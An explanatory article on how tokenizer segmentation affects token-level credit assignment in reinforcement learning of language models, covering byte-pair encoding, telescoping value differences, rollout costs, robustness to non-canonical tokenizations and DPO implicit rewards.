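# How tokenization affects token-level reward and credit assignment in language models

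## Tokens as the units of reward

Large language models read and write text as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text the model handles as single units, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a procedure and a vocabulary that developers fix before they train the model. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model writes one token at a time, this training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. Every training method therefore involves a choice, made explicitly or by default, about how much of a response's score each token deserves. Researchers call this problem credit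 assignment.

Tokenization affects credit assignment because tokenizers can divide the same text in different ways. An answer that counts as 500 decisions under one tokenizer may count as 2,000 under another, with the boundaries in different places.

### How a vocabulary comes about

Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for machine translation, because a system with a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words cannot write words outside that list. The algorithm starts with every word in a body of text split into single characters. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary size equals the number of starting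 characters plus the number of merges.

"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" illustrates byte-pair encoding with the training words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm learns to join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and it also learns the word ending "er". It then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

Modern versions usually start from bytes, the 256 values computers use to store text, so they can encode any text. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the order they were learned. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens, as *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). One token covers roughly three to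 four characters of English, according to a rule of thumb in Qwen's *Key Concepts* documentation page.

Merging adds tokens to the vocabulary without removing the smaller ones they are built from. In Qwen2.5, "The" is a single token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses this example to show that two different token sequences can decode to exactly the same text. Single bytes also stay in the vocabulary. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) converts a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, to write byte by byte without adding any new symbols. The conversion deletes the merged entries from a vocabulary of 248,320 and keeps the 256 single bytes and some special symbols. English text averages 4.35 bytes per token under the original tokenizer, so the converted model takes more than four times as many steps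 to write the same text.

One text thus has many possible segmentations, and only one of them is what the tokenizer itself would produce. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, make the distinction exact. Let $\tau$ be the function that encodes text as tokens and $\kappa$ the one that decodes tokens to text. A token sequence $\delta$ is canonical if it survives a round trip,

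$$\tau(\kappa(\delta)) = \delta,$$

and non-canonical otherwise. The number of non-canonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text; the short string "Hello, world" already has hundreds. None of them ever occurs in text that the tokenizer has encoded for training. A model still gives each of them some probability, because the function that turns its outputs into probabilities never returns an exact zero. So a model can sample "T" followed by "he", even though its tokenizer would always have written "The".

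Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, give its minimum as 1, which a tokenizer reaches when its vocabulary contains every word in the text. For English, Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, measured 1.3 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so a hundred-word answer is about 130 tokens. Gubler's English figure can't be compared directly with those for Chinese and Thai, which are in tokens per character because these languages don't separate words with spaces.

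### Writing as a series of decisions

Applying reinforcement learning requires defining the choices to be made. For language models, text generation is usually described as a Markov decision process over tokens, a formal model in which each choice leads from one state to the next. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the state. The only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The response ends when the model emits a special end token.

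Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ for the state before that token. The model in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each next token, is the policy $\pi$. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The theory then needs four more quantities, for which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give compact definitions. In the simplest setting the reward is the score $R$ of the finished response, which arrives with the last token, and every earlier token earns zero:

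$$r(s_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ ends the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value of a state is the final score to expect from there, an average over every full response $y$ that the policy might still end up with, each weighted by its probability:

$$V(s_t) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid s_t)\, R(x,y).$$

The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point, with $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ standing for the same kind of weighted average:

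$$A(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(x,y) \mid s_t, y_t\right] - V(s_t).$$

And the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the expected score $J$ rises, makes each sampled token more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a state is then the probability that the final answer will be correct. Halfway through a solution, the model writes a minus sign where a plus belongs, and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Nothing else happens between one state and the next, so the advantage of a token is the change in value across it, which is −0.4 for the minus sign. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on credit for single tokens,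 defines advantage the same way. Some lines later the model writes "wait" and starts to recheck its work. The value rises from 0.1 to 0.8 across "wait", giving that token an advantage of +0.7.

The sum in the last formula has one term per token, so the segmentation determines how many terms there are and which text each one covers. It would determine neither if the whole response counted as a single action, as in a contextual bandit. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the classical method of training on human preferences mixes the two views. People compare whole responses, and the reward model learns from those comparisons, but the value function and the updates work token by token.

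### One final score or many small ones

Nobody can compute the true value of a state, because that would require averaging over every possible continuation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular way around this problem. It samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each response's score with the group average, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the example above, if the final answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the mistaken minus sign as much as the "wait" that led to its correction.

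Giving every token equal credit can still work. Han and Hu show that replacing each token's advantage with the response's final score, and subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response, leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The mistaken sign precedes failures more often than successes, so over enough samples training makes it less likely. But the gradient is noisy, because each token's effect is mixed with the effects of all the others in the response, and responses have become long. Zhang's survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts them at about 500 tokens for school-level problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Zhang calls equal credit "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

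A single score at the end is a sparse reward. Dense reward comes at many points within the response, in the hope that training will need fewer samples if the signal already distinguishes good parts from bad ones. One way to provide it is to estimate values. According to the overview in *ASTERISM* (2026), PPO, which is older than GRPO, trains a second network to do this, while a variant called VinePPO restarts the policy from intermediate steps and measures how often it succeeds. The learned estimates tend to be poor. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training data, in which all the states within a response have the same final score as their target, however much they differ in actual progress. To fix this, they show the value network other responses to the same prompt along with their scores, and they report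 more accurate credit and faster improvement of the policy.

Much other work takes its dense signal from elsewhere:

- Implicit rewards come from a model trained on human preferences. The logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a token and that of the model it started from, times a constant, serves as that token's reward.
- Process reward models are separate models that score the intermediate steps of a solution. They learn either from human labels for each step or from final outcomes alone.
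- A teacher model can rate each token a student model writes by the probability the teacher itself would have given it. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) the teacher is the student model itself, with extra feedback such as the correct answer or an error message in its context.

Two of these, the implicit rewards and the teacher's probabilities, assign a number to every token. Process reward models normally score larger steps, but a trainer still has to turn each step's score into updates on its tokens.

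### An action space built by compression

All of this treats the token as the natural unit of choice, but nothing in how a tokenizer is made ensures that it is one. The merges depend on how often symbols appeared next to each other in some body of text, not on meaning or on the tasks the model will later train on. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026), a study of Tagalog, notes that frequency alone determines whether a merge respects the boundary of a morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word. Does credit then land on meaningful units, and if not, does that affect what the model learns?

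Tokens sometimes match meaningful units of text. Qwen's tokenizer splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", which is linguistically reasonable. But GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" at the start of a text into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing". The splits are worse for numbers. Zheng and colleagues describe how the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". By the same rule, 8492079913 becomes "849", "207", "991" and "3". A reward on "991" then applies to the last digit of the thousands and the first two digits of the final group of three, a combination nobody would use when doing addition.

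Conversely, many different actions can carry the same meaning. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) lists variants of the word "but" that differ only in capitalization or in an attached comma, period or hyphen. These are separate tokens that serve the same function in an argument, and what the policy learns about one may not carry over to the others. *Subwords as Skills* (2023), which applies byte-pair encoding to sequences of physical actions instead of text, prunes the pieces left over from merging because near-duplicate actions compete for probability and make exploration harder. It suggests that this redundancy may do little harm in language.

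There is decent evidence for that supposition. Zheng and colleagues gave models prompts in randomly chosen non-canonical segmentations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average over 20 benchmarks. A weaker model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, kept 73.1%. Such models evidently encode a good deal of information about how their tokens are spelled. But segmentation made a large difference to arithmetic in the same experiments. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people write them, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. All of these results concern how models process input, and Dong and Qin caution that robustness to odd segmentations in the input does not imply that a model's training updates are equally robust to them.

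In theory, splitting a word or character into several tokens may do little harm to credit assignment, because the later tokens are often close to forced. Zhang and colleagues observe this for the second and third bytes of a Chinese character in their byte-level model. A forced token hardly changes the value of the state, so its true advantage is close to zero and the credit stays with the token where there was a real choice. The forced token's probability is also already near 1, so its gradient is small. However, this argument requires accurate advantages, which no training method has. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return* points out that with more and smaller actions, an estimate from a limited number of samples has to detect smaller effects at more places.

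## What changes and what stays the same when text is cut differently

A model can write "indivisible" as one token, which gets a single credit, or as several shorter tokens, which each get their own. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li) uses this word as an example in its appendix, which works out how the credits of different segmentations are related.

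### The total and the shares

Take a span of text, such as a word or a line of working, that the model writes in $m$ tokens. Let $h_0$ be the state before the span and $h_j$ the state after its first $j$ tokens. As before, the credit of token $j$ is the change in value across it:

$$\delta_j = V(h_j) - V(h_{j-1}).$$

Adding up the credits cancels every value in the middle of the span, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

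$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \delta_j = V(h_m) - V(h_0).$$

This is a telescoping sum. Only the first and last values remain, so any segmentation with the same start and end states gives the same total. The number and size of the individual credits can differ.

Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.4 before a word and 0.7 after it. If the word is one token, its credit is 0.3. If it is three tokens, the chance might rise to 0.45 after the first and 0.7 after the second, then stay there after the third, which gives credits of 0.05, 0.25 and 0. A token's credit can also have the opposite sign from the word's total. If the word were two tokens, and the chance rose to 0.9 after the first and fell back to 0.7 after the second, the credits would be +0.5 and −0.2. If the same word were a single token, its credit would be 0.3, and the harmful part would not show up.

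The same cancellation applies to a whole response. According to *OPPO*, the advantages of all its tokens add up to about the final score minus the starting value. If a correct response scores 1 and its starting value is 0.4, the advantages add up to about 0.6. The average per token is then about 0.0012 if the response has 500 tokens, and 0.0003 if it has 2,000.

Nothing in this derivation requires $V$ to be the true value. Differences in any quantity that depends only on the state will telescope, including the estimates of a value network, which researchers also call a critic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, build a critic on this fact. They use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule, writing token $y_t$ changes the log-odds by

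$$\log \frac{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})},$$

which compares how likely the token is in responses that succeed and in responses that fail. In the example, the log-odds rise by 1.25 across the word, however many tokens it has. The critic produces one number per token, adds these numbers up, and converts the running total into a value.

A consistent total can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked an ordinary PPO critic against success rates measured by restarting the policy at fixed fractions of each response. The critic predicted the direction of changes in success rate correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.91% at the last, no better than guessing. In a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, their additive critic reached 52.7% and a standard one 50.7%, so the additive design helped only a little. These changes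 were measured over long stretches of text, and changes over single tokens are usually smaller and should be harder to predict.

### The cost of measuring small pieces

The alternative to a critic is to measure value by sampling, as VinePPO does. To test one token, a researcher runs $N$ rollouts, or completed responses, from the state before it and $N$ from the state after it, and compares the success rates. For final scores of 0 or 1, He and Li show that the comparison has the right sign with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ if

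$$N \geq \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\alpha},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value. They derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of random samples strays from its expected value. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an effect of 0.3 needs 82 rollouts from each state. An effect a third as large, 0.1, needs 738.

If a step's credit is spread evenly over $m$ tokens, each token has $1/m$ of the effect, and measuring it takes $m^2$ times as many rollouts. There are also $m$ times as many tokens to test, so evaluating the whole response takes $m^3$ times as many rollouts. For steps of three tokens, these factors are 9 and 27. For steps of twenty tokens, they are 400 and 8,000.

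The formula gives a number of rollouts that is always enough, but fewer will often do, especially when the value is near 0 or 1 and outcomes vary little. Even so, measuring whole steps takes a lot of computation. He and Li sampled 30,000 reasoning steps from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each step they ran 128 rollouts from each of three states: before the step, after it, and after an alternative step written by a teacher model, for a total of 11.5 million rollouts. The average credit of the model's own steps was +0.032 in successful responses and −0.021 in failed ones. By their formula, 128 rollouts guarantee the right sign only for effects of about 0.24 or more. The averages are much more reliable because errors cancel over thousands of steps, but the credit estimates for many individual steps could have the wrong sign.

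The factor of $m^2$ also assumes that credit is spread evenly, as He and Li state. This assumption fails when one token decides the outcome. If a word's three tokens have credits of 0.05, 0.25 and 0, the middle token needs 119 rollouts, not many more than the 82 for the whole word.

In mathematical reasoning, credit seems to be concentrated. In one response that Wang and colleagues examined, a correct line about the case $a = 0$ led to the false claim that "The only solution is x=0", and the value fell by 0.992 across that claim. That claim spans several tokens, but *Cliff Tokens* (2026) runs rollouts from every position in a solution to find single tokens where the chance of success drops significantly. This takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the solution's length, and small changes are too noisy to trust. Concentrated credit therefore removes most of the $m^2$ penalty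 for the token that matters, but finding that token still requires testing all the others.

### Whether the cuts change the value at the end

Because a state consists of tokens rather than text, two different segmentations of a span never end in exactly the same state, although the telescoping argument assumes they do. If one response contains the token "The" and another contains "T" and "he", their states differ from that point on. Their totals agree only if the model behaves the same way in both states. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, call this property tokenization invariance. It means that $f(t_1) \approx f(t_2)$ for any two token sequences $t_1$ and $t_2$ that decode to the same text, where $f$ is the model's output.

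Models clearly don't give all segmentations the same probability. The probability of a text $x$ is the sum over all of them,

$$P(x) = \sum_{t:\,\kappa(t) = x} P(t),$$

where $\kappa$ is the decoding function as before. Researchers call this the marginal probability. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, prove that computing it exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and that finding the single most likely segmentation is NP-complete. The abstract of their own paper has more than $10^{267}$ segmentations in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. In practice, researchers estimate the sum. They sample some segmentations, divide each one's probability under the model by its chance of being sampled, and take the average.

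These estimates put nearly all the probability on the canonical segmentation. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) reports results for models trained on English and German news. Counting up to 128 segmentations instead of one lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.62 to 22.56 on English news. Perplexity fell more on text unlike the training data, by 1.9% for English scientific abstracts and 0.9% for German web pages.

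Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, used a different sampling method that works with any tokenizer and found much the same. The difference in log-likelihood was usually below 0.5%. It reached 1.3% for Basque and 2.0% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches, although a larger model, BLOOM, showed only 0.2% on the same kind of speeches. They also measured the probability GPT-2 gave to the usual segmentation of each word in English Wikipedia. It was above 0.999 for 90% of words and below 0.5 for only 0.7%, such as "semiaquatic" and "temnospondyls".

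A model can give a non-canonical segmentation far more probability than the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model gives a probability of 0.474 to the canonical segmentation of "tongueless" and 0.518 to the more natural "tongue" and "less". For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist" gets 0.0004, while "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" gets 0.9948. Both segmentations of "Hypnopaturist" have four tokens, so counting tokens would not distinguish them, but the credits for the second and third tokens would apply to different letters.

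When a model writes ordinary English, it rarely departs from the canonical tokenization. Longer texts have more places where this can happen, and Geh and colleagues found that the share of generated texts that were entirely canonical fell with length. Most of the non-canonical texts were code or in languages other than English.

These probabilities only indicate how often a model reaches a non-canonical state, not what it does next. Geh and colleagues provide a hint that segmentation matters here too. When they added up the probabilities of several segmentations of each answer to multiple-choice questions, the models' preferred answers changed, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average for three models. The gains are small, and the researchers tuned the number of samples to get them.

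Cao and Rimell provide more direct evidence by measuring loss (the negative log-probability) on words that occur more than once in a document. On English news, the average loss was 4.19 for a word's first occurrence, 2.59 when the word was repeated in the same tokens, and 16.69 when it was repeated in different tokens. The model had learned to copy tokens, but this largely failed to carry over to the same word split differently. Part of the gap between the two kinds of repetition must arise because an unusual segmentation is improbable wherever it appears, so the figures overstate the effect of the earlier occurrence.

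### Cuts inside a token

The middle of a canonical token is an especially awkward place to measure value. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts that stop partway through a likely token. They gave a small Llama model a text ending in "natural language processin", and it assigned the final "g" a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training data, "processing" was always a single token, so the pieces "process" and "in" were strong evidence of a different word.

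In one experiment, models had to repeat a sentence and were given the beginning of the answer. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 93.9% of the time when the supplied text ended at a token boundary, but only 15.4% of the time when it ended at a word boundary inside a token. Across the models and languages tested, including programming languages, accuracy dropped by 61 to 96 percentage points, and larger models did no better.

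This is a problem for anyone who chooses a cut from the text and restarts the policy there to estimate a value. Such cuts often fall inside a token. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for most tokenizers.

A distorted value in the middle of a span cancels out, so it does not affect the total credit. If the measured value after the first piece of the example word were 0.10 instead of 0.45, the credits would be −0.30, +0.60 and 0, which still add up to 0.30. But the individual credits would be misleading, because the first piece would get a penalty for stopping at an odd place and the second would get a reward for repairing the damage. The value might be less distorted than the next token, since the models in these tests sometimes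 continued with different words of the same meaning. In code, however, they tended to skip a character or insert a space, which could easily turn a success into a failure.

### How much value a new segmentation costs

The best evidence about values at the end of a span comes from tests that re-segment a whole prompt and measure how often the model still answers correctly. When answers are scored as right or wrong, accuracy is the average of the values at the end of the prompts, apart from details of how the model samples its answers. A drop in accuracy therefore directly measures how far the invariance fails.

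Zheng and colleagues tested models on English text segmented at random, as discussed earlier, and on the same text split into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran both tests on 27 languages and six tasks. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models lost.

| Test | Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 20 benchmarks (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.6% | 9.2% |
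| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| 27 languages, six tasks (Ghosh and Jyothi) | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both studies, and its performance fell about twice as much in the multilingual one, though the benchmarks were different. Changing the segmentation reduced performance more in languages that the tokenizer already splits into more pieces. Most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, so the position of the boundaries matters apart from the length of the input.

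These losses are large compared with the credit given to individual steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.9% with canonical prompts and 51.5% with random ones, a drop in value of 0.024. This is about the size of the average step credit He and Li measured in a different Qwen model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the drop for OLMo-2-7B was 0.23. But these tests re-segment the entire prompt, and a policy that occasionally samples an odd token changes much less. Zheng and colleagues found that performance falls gradually as segmentations become finer, so one or two odd tokens in a long response probably change its value very little.

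This robustness may not fully carry over to reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues traced it to instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Models without this training produced gibberish after character-level prompts, and even in the best case, less than a third of their words were common English words. The researchers think all models process the odd segmentation as misspelling. A model that only continues text then imitates the mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model treats the prompt as someone else's turn and answers in its own style. In reinforcement learning, the odd tokens are in the model's own response, so this separation doesn't help. However, the instruction-tuned models consistently returned to canonical tokens in their answers, which should limit the damage.

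Larger models lose somewhat less accuracy when prompts are segmented randomly. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school-level math problems, the loss fell from 21.1% for Qwen3-4B to 16.2% for Qwen3-14B. Training on varied segmentations has reduced the loss less. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions, each in up to 30 different segmentations. Its accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical prompts and from 71.8% to 74.8% with randomly segmented ones, but the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%.

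### Operations that break the sum

Even if a new segmentation left the value at both ends unchanged, most training methods would not preserve the total credit. They process the credits before using them, and the total stays the same across segmentations only if they multiply every credit by the same constant, one that doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Averaging over tokens gives the example word a mean credit of 0.30 as one token and 0.10 as three. Discounting shrinks a reward a little more for every token between it and the choice that led to it. Clipping limits each credit separately, so it can reduce one large credit but leave several small ones with the same sum unchanged. Training only on the tokens with the largest credits would keep the 0.25 in the example and might discard the 0.05.

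A common way of estimating advantages in PPO has the same problem. In the undiscounted form that Wang and colleagues analyse, each token's advantage is the final score minus the estimated value just before that token. If the response is correct, the example word gets 0.60 as one token, but 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 as three tokens, a total of 1.45. If the value estimates are accurate, each advantage estimate is right on average over the possible continuations after its token, but an update uses only the few responses the policy sampled.

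Dong and Qin found that splitting some tokens in two changes the training update even when every response keeps the same text, reward and advantage.

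## Implicit rewards from preference training

The implicit rewards of a model trained on human preferences are a source of credit for single tokens, and computing them takes only one pass through that model and one through the model it started from. Restarting the policy to measure the value of every state takes much more compute, too much for routine training.

### From pairs of responses to a number per token

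The usual source of these rewards is direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or a program preferred. The older approach first trains a reward model on such pairs. It then applies reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model at the start of this training. DPO skips both steps. It starts from a formula for the policy $\pi^*$ that perfect reinforcement learning would produce:

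$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of the whole response, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, sets the probability that people prefer response $y^w$ to response $y^l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both responses have the same prompt, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. DPO then replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and scores each response by its scaled log-ratio, written here as a difference of logarithms:

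$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ to minimize the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^w) - \hat r(y^l)\big).$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each log-ratio in the loss is therefore also a sum over tokens, and one token's share of it is the implicit reward

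$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

So far this is only arithmetic. The derivation treats the whole response as one action, and it gives no reason to think that the shares mean anything individually. Rafailov and colleagues supplied a reason in 2024 by repeating the derivation token by token. For the optimal policy they obtain

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

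In this equation, $r(s_t, y_t)$ is the true reward for the token, and $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total reward under any policy from that state onward, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference model. The implicit reward is the true reward plus a change in value, which makes it an advantage. If the true reward arrives only at the end, every earlier token's implicit reward is just a change in value, and these changes telescope as before.

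### Many rewards, one map

Researchers often display implicit rewards by coloring each token of a response. The equation doesn't imply that a strongly colored word is the one the raters objected to.

Suppose a summary of a job offer gives the wrong salary, a mistake that was unlikely beforehand, and raters take off one point for it. If the true reward takes off the point at the end of the summary, the value falls by 1 at the wrong salary. At the end, the reward of −1 cancels the value's rise from −1 to 0. If the true reward instead takes off the point at the wrong salary, the value never changes. In both cases, the implicit reward is −1 at the salary and 0 at the end.

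This holds more generally. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state that is zero once the response has ended, and define a new reward

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The new value function is $V^* - \Phi$, so $\Phi$ drops out of the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all rewards related in this way lead to the same optimal policy and the same preferences between responses to a prompt, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

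A colored map therefore shows where the expected outcome changed. If the raters objected only to a later claim that the job was in management, but a high salary made that claim more likely, part of the penalty would fall on the salary.

Zero is not a neutral point on the map either. If the reference model chooses the next token, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\hat r_t\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right),$$

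where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. This average is negative wherever the models differ, so perfectly ordinary tokens tend to score a little below zero. Rafailov and colleagues use the same fact to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those responses first.

The equation holds exactly only for the optimal policy, so actual training adds another uncertainty. The loss compares the totals for two responses and does not constrain how each total divides among its tokens. This would not matter with unlimited comparisons, because the probabilities of all complete responses determine the probability of every token, but real datasets contain only a few responses to each prompt. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, therefore describe the credit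 of single tokens as "only weakly identified", meaning that many different allocations fit the same outcomes.

### "250" as one token or three

The tokenizer also affects the map of token-level rewards. Suppose the summary gives the salary as "250", which the tokenizer encodes as a single token. The trained model gives this token a probability of 0.6, and the reference model gives it 0.2. The log-ratio is $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$, so with a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.11.

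Now suppose the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. The probabilities under the trained and reference models might be 0.75 and 0.5 for "2", 0.8 and 0.4 for "5", and 1 and 1 for "0". Multiplying each model's probabilities gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the whole number, as before. The log-ratios of the digits are 0.41, 0.69 and 0, which again add up to 1.10.

The "0" gets nothing because neither model considered any other digit after "25". The other two digits share the credit because some of the alternatives to 250 began with another digit and some began with "2" but continued differently. With other alternatives, the same number with the same total would have its credit elsewhere:

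| Alternatives to "250" that the models considered | "2" | "5" | "0" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some begin with "2", others don't | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.10 |
| None begins with "2" (such as 380) | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| All begin with "2", none with "25" (such as 220) | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| All begin with "25" (such as 255) | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Credit falls on the token where the response first differs from its alternatives. The vocabulary determines which token that is, because two texts can only diverge at a token boundary. Under Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which groups digits in threes, all four rows would show one token with a log-ratio of 1.10. Similarly, a preference between "management" and "manager" shows up on the ending if the tokenizer splits both words after "manage", and on the whole word if each is a single token.

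Here too, one token's log-ratio can have the opposite sign from that of the whole number. If the probability of "2" fell from 0.8 under the reference model to 0.65 under the trained one, and the probability of "5" rose from 0.25 to 0.923, the log-ratios would be −0.21 and +1.31. The "2" would look like a mistake, even though training had made 250 three times as likely.

The totals match in these examples because the probabilities were chosen to make them match. Retokenizing the text for a single model would not ensure this. If "250" was always one token in a model's training data, the model assigns the sequence "2", "5", "0" a tiny probability both before and after DPO. The preference pairs never contain that sequence, so nothing in training controls the ratio between the two probabilities.

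### Whether the credit lands in the right place

The best-known evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had told an interviewer that they expected $38,000 to $45,000, was offered $38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers altered a correct summary of this post so that the offer was "250k" and the entry-level job was a "management position", then colored each token by its implicit reward. Both errors stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values in the two versions. In two more examples, the tokens that stood out were a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that did not belong in the summaries.

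This result is encouraging because the training data contained no labels for individual words. But it comes from only three examples, all with blatant errors. There is no count of how often the method fails and no comparison with a simpler way of spotting odd words. Rafailov and colleagues call the observations qualitative and ask for larger studies. The spacing of the figure's text also suggests that "250" was one token, in which case the demonstration cannot show how credit is divided within a number.

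*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the idea quantitatively, though not on a DPO model. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B a description of a user's views and measured how this changed the log-probability of each token in a statement. The largest changes, relative to the rest of the statement, came at the words the researchers had swapped to agree or conflict with those views. A log-ratio can evidently be well localized, at least when the difference between the two models comes from a prompt.

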